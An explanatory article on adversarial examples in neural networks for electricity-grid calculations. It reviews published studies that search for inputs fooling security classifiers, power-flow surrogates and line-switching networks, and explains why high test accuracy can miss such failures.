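# Adversarial examples in power-system neural networks and retraining on verified counterexamples

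## What is an adversarial example in a power-system neural network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a large set of known answers. Engineers have trained such networks to do some of the calculations used to run an electricity grid, such as whether a given state of the grid is safe or how much each power station should produce. An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong even though it gets a very similar input right. The term comes from image recognition, where researchers showed in the 2010s that a tiny change to a picture could make an otherwise accurate network misidentify it. In a grid, the inputs are loads, generator outputs and voltages, so an adversarial example may simply be the state the grid reaches ten minutes from now.

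### The calculation that the network replaces

In a simple example grid, two generators supply a town. Generator A is far away, connected to the town by two identical power lines that can carry 100 MW each. It can produce up to 200 MW at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour. Generator B is in the town and can produce up to 150 MW at 50 dollars per megawatt-hour. An operating point is one state of this grid, described by the town's load, the output of each generator and, where a calculation needs them, the voltages. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, so the load and A's output together determine B's output.

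Suppose the town draws 150 MW. The cheapest plan leaves B idle and sends 75 MW from A down each line. Everything stays within its limits, and the hour costs 3,000 dollars. If a falling tree then takes out one line, all 150 MW shift to the other, which can carry only 100 MW, and the protection equipment disconnects that line too unless somebody acts quickly. Operators guard against this with N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single listed component. With both lines on the list, A can produce at most 100 MW, B supplies the other 50 MW, and the hour costs 4,500 dollars.

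The meaning of "secure" therefore depends on which outages are on the list. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) brought formal verification of neural networks to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They considered the loss of 24 lines in one study of a 162-bus grid and of only five lines in another. (A bus is a node where lines, generators and loads meet.) In a 14-bus grid, they left out two lines whose loss the grid could not withstand at all.

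The calculation of the cheapest generator settings that respect the limits is optimal power flow (OPF), and it comes in two main versions. AC-OPF uses the full physics. Each bus has a voltage magnitude V, which engineers usually express in per unit (pu), with 1.0 pu as the nominal value, and a voltage angle θ. *Test Time Training* style papers and textbooks alike start from the same relation; in the notation of *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates* (2025), the active power that enters the grid at bus i is

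Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where G and B describe the lines. A twin equation covers reactive power, the part that swings back and forth without doing work but holds up the voltage. A power-flow calculation finds the voltages that satisfy these equations for given injections. The usual method, Newton-Raphson, starts from a guess and corrects it until the mismatch between specified and calculated power has all but vanished. AC-OPF adds the search for the lowest cost, along with limits on generators, voltages and lines, and the curved equations make a guaranteed optimum hard to compute.

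DC-OPF is a linear approximation that holds voltage magnitudes fixed and ignores reactive power and losses, so the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The figures for the town come from this approximation. An operating point that passes the DC check can still fail the AC one. Under the AC equations, some of A's 100 MW would be lost as heat in the lines, and with one line out, the town's voltage might fall below its limit even though the remaining line could carry the load.

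### Three jobs for a network, and how much time each saves

A security classifier takes an operating point and labels it safe or unsafe. It replaces a long check in which the operator solves the power flow for the intact grid, then again for each line whose loss is in question (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026, *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*). In their 14-bus study, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also tested, for every outage, whether the generators would settle again after a small disturbance. Over 1,000 random operating points, the full check took 0.22 seconds on average, compared with 0.00007 seconds for the network. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis call that a factor of 1,000, but the two averages, taken at face value, give about 3,000. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) describes the intended use, in which the network screens a very large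 number of scenarios and the operator studies the few critical ones with conventional tools.

An optimal power flow (OPF) proxy predicts the solution of an OPF from the loads. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) compare two designs in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. One predicts the active power and voltage setting of each generator, and a conventional power flow then computes the rest of the grid's state, which adds computing time. The other predicts the voltage at every bus, and the flows and injections are calculated from it algebraically, but the load that the predicted voltages imply differs slightly from the actual load. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine reports that a well-trained proxy can be up to 1,000 times faster than conventional optimisation. In *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026), a network corrects a DC solution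 and a conventional solver finishes the calculation, and the whole process is 40 times faster than ordinary optimisation.

A power-flow surrogate takes two known quantities per bus (active and reactive power at a load bus, active power and voltage magnitude at a generator bus) and predicts the remaining voltages, without optimising anything. The case for using a surrogate because it is faster is weakest for this type. Donnot, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses*, ran three published surrogates against nine conventional solvers on the same grids. The seven solvers that run on ordinary processors differed in speed by a factor of several hundred to a thousand, so a surrogate's apparent speed advantage depends heavily on which solver it is compared with. The fastest surrogate beat the best conventional solver on a single processor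 core but lost to it on the full processor. The conventional solvers were also far more accurate.

Donnot and colleagues tested only graph neural networks, which mirror the layout of the grid, and they accept that learned methods have shown real gains on OPF. Still, their warning about baselines applies beyond their experiment. The 14-bus timing above came from a laptop running general research software, so it doesn't show how much faster a network would be than the fastest solver of 2026. Networks also need labelled training data before they can give fast answers. For their AC study of the 162-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had to label 121,358 operating points by conventional means. Networks look most worthwhile where one evaluation replaces a hard optimisation or a long list of outage checks, and where the number of later queries is much larger than the number of training points.

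### How the network computes and learns

Most of the networks in this field are ReLU networks (from "rectified linear unit"). The input enters as a list of numbers z₀. Each hidden layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and replaces every negative result by zero:

zₖ₊₁ = max(0, Wₖzₖ + bₖ).

The last layer omits the max step. In a classifier, it produces two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and the higher score determines the label. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis count a tie as unsafe.

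Suppose the neural network for the town has a single neuron, which computes z = max(0, x − 0.5). Here x is A's output as a share of its 200 MW range, so the true N-1 limit of 100 MW is at x = 0.5. The network's "unsafe" score is z, and its "safe" score is a constant 0.02. It labels the grid safe as long as z is below 0.02, which corresponds to 104 MW, so it wrongly labels the grid safe when A's output is between 100 and 104 MW.

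In a real network, the weights and biases come from training, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the known answers. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities (the probability of "safe" is e raised to the safe score, divided by the sum of that and e raised to the unsafe score), and the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true label. This loss penalizes a dangerous mistake exactly as much as one that only costs money. For an OPF proxy, the basic loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and correct settings, to which Giraud and colleagues add penalties for breaching grid limits. Rahman and colleagues train their surrogate without solved examples, using a loss that measures how far the predicted voltages are from satisfying the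 power-flow equations.

Developers keep some of the labelled data out of training so they can test the network on points it was not trained on. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis train on 85 percent of the data and test on the other 15 percent. Test accuracy is the share of test points that the network labels correctly. If the test points are spread evenly over A's range, the one-neuron network above has a test accuracy of 98 percent.

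### Small changes, right and wrong

The ground truth for an input is the answer that the conventional calculation gives for it. For a classifier, this calculation runs the power flow for the intact grid and for every listed outage, then compares the results with the limits. The ground truth therefore depends on the chosen model, and a network that matches the DC calculation perfectly also reproduces every error of the DC approximation.

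The perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed in any input, as a share of that input's range. All inputs may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction. A's output has a range of 200 MW, so an ε of 3 percent allows it to move up or down by 6 MW. An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong, judged against the ground truth, even though it lies within ε of an input the network gets right.

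A change of label is neither necessary nor sufficient for such an error. The one-neuron network correctly labels 99 MW safe. If A's output rises from there to 105 MW, the label changes to "unsafe", which is correct because the grid has crossed its limit. If the output rises only to 102 MW, the label stays "safe" when it should have changed. The network makes the same error at 102 MW when the output falls from 105 MW, but in that case the label changes, from a correct "unsafe" to a wrong "safe".

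Adversarial accuracy, a common measure of robustness, is the share of samples that the network classifies correctly and whose label it keeps for every input within ε. The correct label change at 105 MW therefore lowers the score, but the missed change at 102 MW does not. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis note that the measure depends only on the network's labels, so they compute the ground truth for each input whose label changes before calling it an adversarial example. An input is a verified counterexample once a search of the network has found an error there and the conventional calculation has confirmed it.

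The other two kinds of network predict voltages or generator settings, which are hardly ever exact, so calling a prediction "wrong" requires a threshold. For an OPF proxy, IEEE Power & Energy Magazine suggests that predictions should breach no limit by more than 1 percent and cost at most 1 percent more than the optimum. An adversarial example for a proxy is a load pattern that is close to one the proxy handles well, but for which the predicted settings fall outside such a tolerance. The limits are easy to check with a power flow, but the cost is harder to judge under AC-OPF because the conventional solver may have missed the cheapest solution.

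### What separates grids from images

In image recognition, no calculation can determine whether a picture shows a green traffic light, so researchers keep the change too small for a person to notice and assume that the correct label stays the same. That assumption fails for a grid, where a change of 2 MW may push the system past a real limit. However, an engineer can find the correct answer for any grid input by running the conventional calculation, though it may be slow. This is why it makes sense to add the inputs that fool a network to its training data with correct labels.

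The other difference is that the inputs have to obey physics. Any grid of pixels is a possible picture, but a load of 50 MW with A producing 90 MW would require B to produce minus 40 MW, which is impossible, so a wrong label for that combination does no harm. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) notes that verification problems for power systems must often include the network equations for this reason. In a small experiment, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis searched for the largest wind output that a 9-bus classifier would label "safe". The search first returned 97.4 percent of the wind farm's capacity, with the variable load and the other adjustable generators at zero, so the remaining generator would have had to absorb all the wind power. When they added the power balance as a condition, the result fell to 90.3 percent, much closer to the true value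 of 92.5 percent.

An adversarial example doesn't require an attacker. Ordinary changes in load, such as those on a cold evening, can produce an input that the network gets wrong. An attacker might produce one deliberately by falsifying measurements, but this adds a separate problem because the measurements no longer match the actual state of the grid. Even a network with no adversarial examples would then give an answer that is correct for the false measurements but may be wrong for the actual grid.

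### False "safe" and false "unsafe"

At 102 MW the one-neuron network labels an insecure state safe. If the bias were −0.46 instead of −0.5, the label would switch at 96 MW, and the network would instead label some secure states unsafe. An operator who trusted it would then move up to 4 MW from A to B for no benefit, at a cost of 30 dollars per megawatt-hour. In the screening arrangement, a false "unsafe" does even less harm because the conventional study that follows will clear the point. A false "safe" is not studied further, and if the wrong line then fails, equipment overloads or customers lose supply.

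A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error: labelling safe points unsafe and labelling unsafe points safe. In the AC study of the 162-bus grid, the classifier labelled 90.5 percent of 18,204 test points correctly. It labelled 1,112 of the 4,260 safe points unsafe, about a quarter, and 609 of the 13,944 unsafe points safe. The 14-bus classifier made three mistakes on 1,500 test points, all of them safe points labelled unsafe.

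A label also doesn't indicate how severe a violation is. At 102 MW the surviving line would run 2 percent over its rating, while Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, in their 14-bus study, allowed lines an extra 12.5 percent as emergency capacity after an outage. Some false "safe" labels near the boundary will involve similarly mild violations, and others will involve a voltage collapse. Severity is easier to judge with an OPF proxy, because it outputs generator settings or voltages, and the size of any violation can be calculated from them.

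## Which failures have been found in networks that do well on ordinary data?

By 2018, engineers had built neural networks for load forecasting, fault detection and security assessment, and they usually judged each one by its accuracy on held-out data. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, asked how small, deliberate changes to the inputs would affect that accuracy. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a review of such attacks, credits them with asking this first. Other researchers have since searched for any permitted input on which a classifier, a power-flow surrogate or a line-switching network goes badly wrong, whether or not an attacker would supply it.

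### Voltage recordings and an office building

Chen and colleagues adapted their method from image recognition. Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the inputs to raise it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all small changes δ,

where f is the network, x the true input and y the correct answer. Instead of solving this exactly, they took a single step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and changed only the inputs with the most influence. They calculated the step on a substitute network that they had trained themselves, so an attacker would need the data but not the operator's network.

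Chen and colleagues first attacked a network that labels a short voltage recording as normal or as a sag, an impulse or a distortion. It labelled 97.5 percent of the test recordings correctly. When they changed 40 percent of the values in each recording at a noise level of 0.1, accuracy fell to 67.5 percent. They claim in their introduction that the network misclassified over 70 percent of the altered signals, which is hard to reconcile with this result, but only the 67.5 percent figure is given with its settings. Changing 10 percent of the values at a noise level of 0.03 was enough to fool the network on some recordings. They also show altered impulses and distortions that a technician would still recognise but the network labels normal. The experiment was small, with 800 recordings, 200 of them used for testing.

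The second target forecasts the electricity use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle from two hours of data on temperature, occupancy and similar quantities. Its average error on unaltered data was 5.29 percent. Chen and colleagues changed a tenth of the inputs. At a noise level of 0.01, the temperature data changed by 0.35 percent on average and the occupancy data by 2.44 percent, and the forecast error rose to 25.90 percent. At a noise level of 0.05, the forecast error rose to 55.37 percent, but the occupancy data changed by 12.36 percent, which a building manager might well notice.

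These errors come from falsified data, which changes the records but not the amount of electricity the building uses. If occupancy really rose by 2.44 percent, consumption would change a little too, and part of the shift in the forecast would be correct. That part would be small, because so few extra people would hardly change a building's consumption by a fifth.

### Safe grid states that a classifier rejects

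Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis looked for the same weakness in security classifiers. They replaced the single step with a complete search, which finds an input within ε of a test point that the classifier labels differently from that point, whenever one exists.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's 14-bus classifier takes the outputs of four generators, each as a share of its range. At (1.0, 1.0, 0.4444, 0.7778) the grid is safe and the network labels it safe. If every generator's output falls by 0.5 percent of its range, the label becomes "unsafe" although the grid is still safe. They report two more test points with the same fault at an ε of 1 percent, though the altered inputs they print for these two are 2.5 percent away from the original points.

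Only 15 of the 1,500 test points are safe, so a network that labelled every point "unsafe" would score 99.0 percent, close to this network's 99.8 percent. This network classified 12 of the 15 safe points correctly, but three of those 12 have a close neighbour that it wrongly labels unsafe. These three errors would cost an operator money without making the system less secure.

The classifier for the 162-bus grid under the DC equations has 17 inputs (12 generators and five wind farms), and Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis gave it roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples. It labels 99.4 percent of 3,000 test points correctly according to their published counts, or 99.7 percent according to their text. More than 99 percent of the test points keep their label when the inputs change by up to 1 percent. When ε, the limit on the change, is 10 percent, 129 of the points (4.3 percent) have an adversarial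 example.

Ten percent is a big step, though, since it allows a change of up to 50 MW for a wind farm rated at 500 MW. An error that far from the starting point is weak evidence that the network is fragile, but better evidence for Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's conclusion that the network has misplaced the boundary between safe and unsafe in parts of the input space. They don't say how many of the 129 are false "safe" labels, which an operator would most want to know.

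Another classifier, for a 162-bus grid under the AC equations, did much worse. At an ε of 0.1 percent, which is at most 0.5 MW for a 500 MW wind farm, 4.2 percent of its test points have an adversarial example, rising to 31.6 percent at an ε of 1 percent. The network was already unreliable, with an accuracy of only 90.5 percent. The choice of data also matters, because Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis drew most of the samples from close to the security boundary, where a small error in the learned boundary affects many points. They retrained only a separate network for a 9-bus grid, not any of these three.

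### Low voltages that a surrogate misses

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, tested a far larger network on the 14-bus grid. This graph neural network has about 7.5 million parameters and predicts AC power flow. Its design, CANOS-PF, ranks among the best in a recent benchmark. Parker trained it on 48,600 solved power flows, all with every line in service, and its mean squared error on that data was 0.0003. He gives no figure for held-out data, but his losses are comparable to published ones for the same design.

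Parker put the power-flow equations into the search alongside the network, so every point that the search returns comes with a solution to compare the prediction with. His maximum-error search looks for the largest error in one chosen output:

maximise ŷᵢ − yᵢ over x, with L ≤ x ≤ U,

where x is the input, ŷ the network's prediction, y the solution of the equations, and L and U the limits on the inputs. He ran it twice for each bus, once for the largest overestimate and once for the largest underestimate, and 23 of the 28 searches converged. The errors reached 3.7 pu in reactive power and 0.08 pu in voltage. On the 100 MVA base of the standard 14-bus case, 3.7 pu is 370 megavolt-amperes of reactive power. The voltage overestimates were generally larger than the underestimates. Parker infers that the network struggles when the true voltage is low, which is exactly when an operator needs a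 warning.

The other search starts from a training point x₀ and looks for the smallest change that hides a violation:

minimise Σⱼ |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| subject to ŷᵢ ≥ 0.94 and yᵢ ≤ 0.90.

The lowest permitted voltage is 0.94 pu. At any point that meets these conditions, the network predicts a permitted voltage while the true one is at least 0.04 pu below that limit. Parker ran a search for each combination of nine load buses and ten training points, and 64 of the 90 searches converged. Most of those changed two inputs or fewer. One only lowered the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 pu, to 0.97 pu, while another changed six inputs by a total of 1.03 pu. The results depended heavily on the starting point. The search succeeded for all nine buses from two of the training points, but for only three buses from another.

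Over the 87 points that the two searches produced, the mean squared error averaged 0.7, more than 2,000 times the training figure. The power-balance loss, which measures how far the predictions are from satisfying the power-flow equations, rose much less, from 0.016 to 0.3. But it had never exceeded 0.017 on the training data, so a simple check of the power balance would probably have flagged most of these points. Such a check can also catch bad predictions that have small voltage errors. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) examines four surrogates of different designs, with no attacker involved, and finds that small voltage errors can come with large power-balance violations, depending on the direction of the error as well as its size.

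Parker's largest errors need some caution because the AC equations can have several solutions for the same inputs, and a search of this kind may return any of them. For some of the errors, the network's output may therefore have been compared with a solution that an ordinary power-flow calculation would not return, and Parker reports no check for this. The 31 failed searches are inconclusive because the solver finds only local solutions and assumes a smoothness that ReLU layers lack.

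The demonstration also covers only one network on one small grid, with every load fixed. Parker expects worse points if the loads can vary. He did not retrain the network, but he suggests that more training data with voltages near the lower limit could make it more robust.

### Lost load from a line-switching network

In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied networks that choose which power lines to switch off. Their errors can do damage more directly than a wrong voltage prediction, which is harmless until somebody acts on it. A utility can switch off lines to prevent them from starting wildfires, but this cuts off some customers (load shedding). Finding the best set of lines takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, so they trained networks to imitate the calculation. Each network receives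 the loads, the fire risk of each line and a number α that sets the weight of fire risk relative to lost supply. After the network chooses the lines, a conventional calculation readjusts the generators to keep as many customers connected as possible.

The search looks for the inputs that leave the most load unserved even after this readjustment:

maximise over the inputs [ minimise over the generator settings (unserved load) ].

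The loads could vary by 25 percent in either direction, and the line risks and α could range from 0.25 to 0.75. Chevalier and colleagues could not solve the problem exactly, so they solved a simplified version and then ran the AC calculation on the result. This gives an amount of unserved load that inputs in these ranges can cause, but not necessarily the largest. For comparison, they fed 100 random inputs to each network. In the table, the first number is the unserved load that the search found, and the second is the largest among the random inputs.

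| Grid | 32 neurons per hidden layer | 128 neurons | 512 neurons | 2,048 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 2.89 / 1.99 | 2.59 / 1.72 | 2.97 / 1.90 | 2.35 / 2.05 |
| 24-bus | 20.79 / 5.78 | 20.44 / 6.37 | 20.79 / 6.80 | 18.97 / 7.30 |
| 118-bus | 28.18 / 23.07 | 35.77 / 28.88 | 39.13 / 27.21 | 38.68 / 27.22 |

In all 12 cases, the search found a larger loss than the random inputs produced. The loss was roughly three times as large on the 24-bus grid and between 22 and 44 percent larger on the 118-bus grid. Each search took between one and 31 seconds. Chevalier and colleagues give no unit for the losses, so the ratios are safer to use than the amounts. They also discarded random inputs for which the final calculation failed, which could happen on the 118-bus grid because the network had switched off many lines. If those inputs would have produced the largest losses, the random figures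 are too low.

It is unclear how much of the lost load is due to errors by the networks. At a high α, the networks are supposed to switch lines off, and a grid with loads 25 percent above normal might lose some supply even under the best possible switching. Chevalier and colleagues did not compute the optimal switching for the same inputs. Without that comparison, a large loss of load is a bad outcome but has not been shown to be an error, so it does not strictly count as an adversarial example.

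They examined the inputs the search picked for the largest 14-bus network. It had raised most active loads to their upper limit and lowered most reactive loads. The lower reactive loads are odd, because a grid with less reactive load is usually easier to run. Their explanation is that low reactive load lets the switching calculation turn off more lines while serving the same customers. The network has learned to turn off more lines in these conditions, and with fewer lines in service the grid then sheds more load.

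### What an attacker would need

An attacker who wants to feed false data to a neural network in a control room has to get it past the operator's existing checks. Grid operators collect measurements from substations and use state estimation to calculate the most plausible state of the grid from readings that never quite agree. They use these estimates for contingency analysis, optimal power flow and dispatch (*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, 2026). The standard safeguard flags readings that fit badly with the rest. It can catch faulty sensors and isolated bad readings, but it can miss a set of false readings that agree with one another. Attackers can construct such a set from a model of the grid or, with newer methods, by learning from historical measurements.

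This requirement makes attacks harder than in image recognition. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), the kinds of changes that fool image classifiers may fail against networks that detect false grid measurements, because the altered data must also obey the physics and stay inconspicuous. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which power balance, power limits and the bad-data check made security classifiers harder to fool.

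Forecasts are more exposed, since much of their input comes from outside the utility. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues review, an attacker with no access to the network shifted a wind-speed prediction by more than 10 percent by changing weather data by 1 percent. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who can only send queries to a cloud-based load-forecasting service, and traces the false forecast's effect on the plan for restoring supply after an outage. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) reports significant shifts in electricity-price forecasts, which factories use to schedule their consumption. *Mind the Intention* (2026) lists further attacks that raised dispatch costs through load forecasts or undermined grid operation through solar forecasts.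 In all of these attacks, as in the 2018 office-building test, the altered data no longer match real conditions.

*QSTAformer* (2025) describes tests of a voltage-stability classifier against attackers with full and with limited knowledge. The attacks change measured voltages by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 pu, which the paper justifies as within normal sensor error under the IEEE C37.118 standard. That is doubtful for 0.03 and 0.05 pu, since the standard limits total error to 1 percent under steady conditions.

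Most research of this kind assumes that the attacker knows a great deal. Zhang and colleagues cite eleven studies that assume complete knowledge of the grid and of the network's inputs, and only four that assume limited knowledge. The study by Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis is among the eleven. They and Parker naturally assume full knowledge, because they examine a network as its owner would before using it. But this makes their results a poor guide to what an outsider could do. To exploit Parker's simplest example, an attacker would have to know which voltage setting to target and then change or falsify it. To produce the worst cases found by Chevalier and colleagues, an attacker would have to falsify load data across most of the grid and sometimes also control α, which the operator chooses.

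An attacker could also tamper with the training data. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) points out that a false input in operation spoils a single answer, whereas false training data can affect every answer until the network is retrained. Any method that keeps adding new points to the training data therefore has to protect those points.

Real attacks on power companies have so far used simpler methods. Zhang and colleagues describe the BlackEnergy attack on the Ukrainian grid, in which malicious email attachments gave access to a utility's business network and the attackers could open breakers at substations. They also mention malware in Mumbai's energy management system and a ransomware attack on a renewable energy company in 2021. None of these attacks worked by misleading a neural network, and no study discussed here documents a real grid incident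 caused by an adversarial example. This is only mildly reassuring, because there may have been few networks to attack. Two of the applications to real transmission systems that Zhang and colleagues name, the European iTesla project and a tool for the Entergy system in New Orleans, use decision trees.

### States the grid could reach by itself

Some of the failures can happen without an attacker. In the 14-bus example of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, four generators each reduce their output by half a percent of their range, which could happen in any minute of normal operation. The larger steps in the 162-bus DC study are less routine, but wind farms can gain or lose 10 percent of their capacity when the weather changes. It is less likely that all 17 inputs would move by exactly the amounts the search picked.

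Parker's examples depend on voltage settings, which operators choose. A setting of 0.97 pu at one bus is within the limits and could easily occur. The other four examples he lists have two to five settings at or near the minimum of 0.94 pu at the same time. An operator would have little reason to choose that, but an optimisation program that used the network in place of the power-flow equations might, since it would try any permitted combination that looked cheap. The inputs that Chevalier and colleagues found are the least natural, with most active loads 25 percent above normal and most reactive loads 25 percent below. This would be very unusual on a real grid, because the same equipment draws both kinds of load and they usually rise and fall together.

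None of these studies estimates how often the inputs it found would occur in practice. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis count how many test points have a failure nearby, but those points are artificial. Parker and Chevalier and colleagues report the worst cases that a search could find.

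## Why does a high test score not rule these failures out?

A test score is usually a fair estimate of how often a network errs on inputs that resemble the test data. Several of the networks in the previous section scored well above 95 percent. The tests missed their failures because an average gives little information about how large the errors are or where they occur, and because even a large set of samples leaves most of the input space untested.

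### Large errors with little weight

Training minimises the average loss over the N training samples:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Suppose an OPF proxy trains on 80,000 samples with squared error as its loss, and on one of them it misses a generator's correct setting by half of that generator's range. This miss adds as much to the average loss as an error of 0.18 percent of the range on every sample. Removing a trivial error everywhere therefore lowers the loss about as much as removing one that could overload a line, and inputs missing from the training data don't affect the loss at all.

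If this explanation is right, a loss that gives large errors more weight should improve the worst case. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that adding a penalty for generator-limit violations to the loss cut the worst-case generation violation by at least 25 percent, and that making the penalty rise more steeply for large violations cut it by at least another 20 percent.

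Averages can also make a trained network look better than it is. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared about a dozen OPF methods on the same data. On a 300-bus grid under the DC equations, plain linear regression came within 0.003 percent of the optimal cost on average, because too much output at one generator offset too little at another, but it still breached grid limits. In the same study, increasing the training data for a 118-bus grid from 1,000 to 35,000 samples generally made the neural networks' predictions more accurate but did not consistently reduce their breaches of generator limits under the DC equations.

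### Two error rates in one score

A security classifier's accuracy is the average of its accuracy on safe points and its accuracy on unsafe points, weighted by each group's share of the test data. The table shows this calculation for two of the classifiers that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tested.

| | 14-bus grid | 162-bus grid, AC |
|---|---|---|
| Safe test points | 15 | 4,260 |
| of which labelled unsafe | 3 (20%) | 1,112 (26.1%) |
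| Unsafe test points | 1,485 | 13,944 |
| of which labelled safe | 0 (0%) | 609 (4.4%) |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy of answering "unsafe" every time | 99.0% | 76.6% |

The 14-bus network misclassified three of the 15 safe points, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Its error rate on safe points was one fifth, but with so few points, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 4 and 48 percent.

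On the 162-bus grid, the network labels 3,757 cases "safe", and about one in six of these labels is wrong. An operator would want to know this error rate but couldn't work it out from the accuracy of 90.5 percent.

The one-in-six figure also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe points. If only 1 percent of the points were unsafe and the network kept the same error rate on each kind, fewer than one "safe" label in a thousand would be wrong. But accuracy would drop to 74 percent, because most of the points would be safe, and the network misclassifies safe points more often than unsafe ones.

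### Errors near the boundary, between the samples

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis plotted new points for two of their classifiers, 1,000 for the 9-bus grid and 400 for the 14-bus grid, and found the errors along the boundary between safe and unsafe points. Far from the boundary, a rough fit is good enough because all of a point's neighbours share its label. Near it, the network has to place its decision boundary precisely, usually from few samples.

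For the 14-bus system, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used 10,000 equally spaced points over four generators, so each generator takes only ten values, spaced 11 percent of its range apart. Training and test points both come from this lattice. The adversarial example half a percent away from a correctly labelled point lies between lattice points, so no test on this data could have found it. A lattice with half-percent steps would need 1.6 billion points, and labelling them at 0.22 seconds per conventional check would take the same laptop more than 11 years.

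Even spacing also puts most of the samples in easy cases, since only 1.36 percent of the 14-bus points are safe. It would have failed for the 162-bus AC grid, where Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis could prove that all but 6 parts in 10 billion of the input space were unsafe, so they concentrated their samples near the boundary. Because the 90.5 percent was measured on hard cases and the 99.8 percent on mostly easy ones, we can't tell much about which network is better by comparing them.

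### What random tests miss

Suppose faulty inputs fill a share p of the input space. The probability that N independent random tests all miss them is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If a network errs on 1 in 100,000 inputs, the chance that 10,000 random tests all miss the fault is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty input requires about 300,000 tests. That takes 18 hours of conventional checks at the 14-bus speed, which is practical, but a fault ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests. If 10,000 tests find no error, they show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

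Random tests miss failures much more easily as the number of inputs grows. If a network fails whenever every input is in the upper half of its range, then with four inputs the failure region is a sixteenth of the input space, and random tests would hit it quickly. With the 17 inputs of the 162-bus DC classifier, the region is 1 part in 131,072, and 10,000 random tests would miss it 93 percent of the time. With the 29 inputs of the AC classifier, it is 1 part in 537 million. For a proxy with 99 loads, no feasible number of random tests would find it, even though it is ordinary for all loads to be fairly high on a winter evening.

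More inputs can also bring errors closer to correctly handled points. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves for points on a high-dimensional sphere that the error rate alone limits the average distance to the nearest error, whatever the model. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a similar result for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input. If the network errs on at least a share μ of the noisy points, the median distance from a noisy point to the nearest error is at most

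−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1 in 100,000 this comes to 4.3σ. The noise itself moves a point by about σ times the square root of the number of inputs, which is 2σ for four inputs and 10σ for 100. The formula is thus no help for the 14-bus classifier. For a proxy with 100 loads, it puts an error less than half as far away as the noise typically moves a point. The reason, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains, is that in such spaces most correctly classified points lie close to the edge of the error region.

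This geometry is probably only part of the explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses doubt that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself, and the 2019 experiments used images. For classifiers with only a few inputs, gaps between the samples are a more convincing explanation.

### Test data with the same gaps as the training data

Developers usually generate one dataset and split it at random, so the test data have the same gaps as the training data. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) point out in *PGLearn* that most studies of OPF proxies vary each load independently, so the highs and lows cancel. With 99 loads of equal size, each anywhere between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum, total demand averages 80 percent with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. About three samples in 10,000 would exceed 84 percent, and practically none would reach 95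 percent. Klamkin and colleagues show the same narrowing on a 1,354-bus grid and conclude that networks trained on such data can be expected to work only within a small range of total demand. *PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for power-flow surrogates, also rejects the common practice of varying loads by up to 20 percent because it produces too little variety.

### Exact worst cases on seven grids

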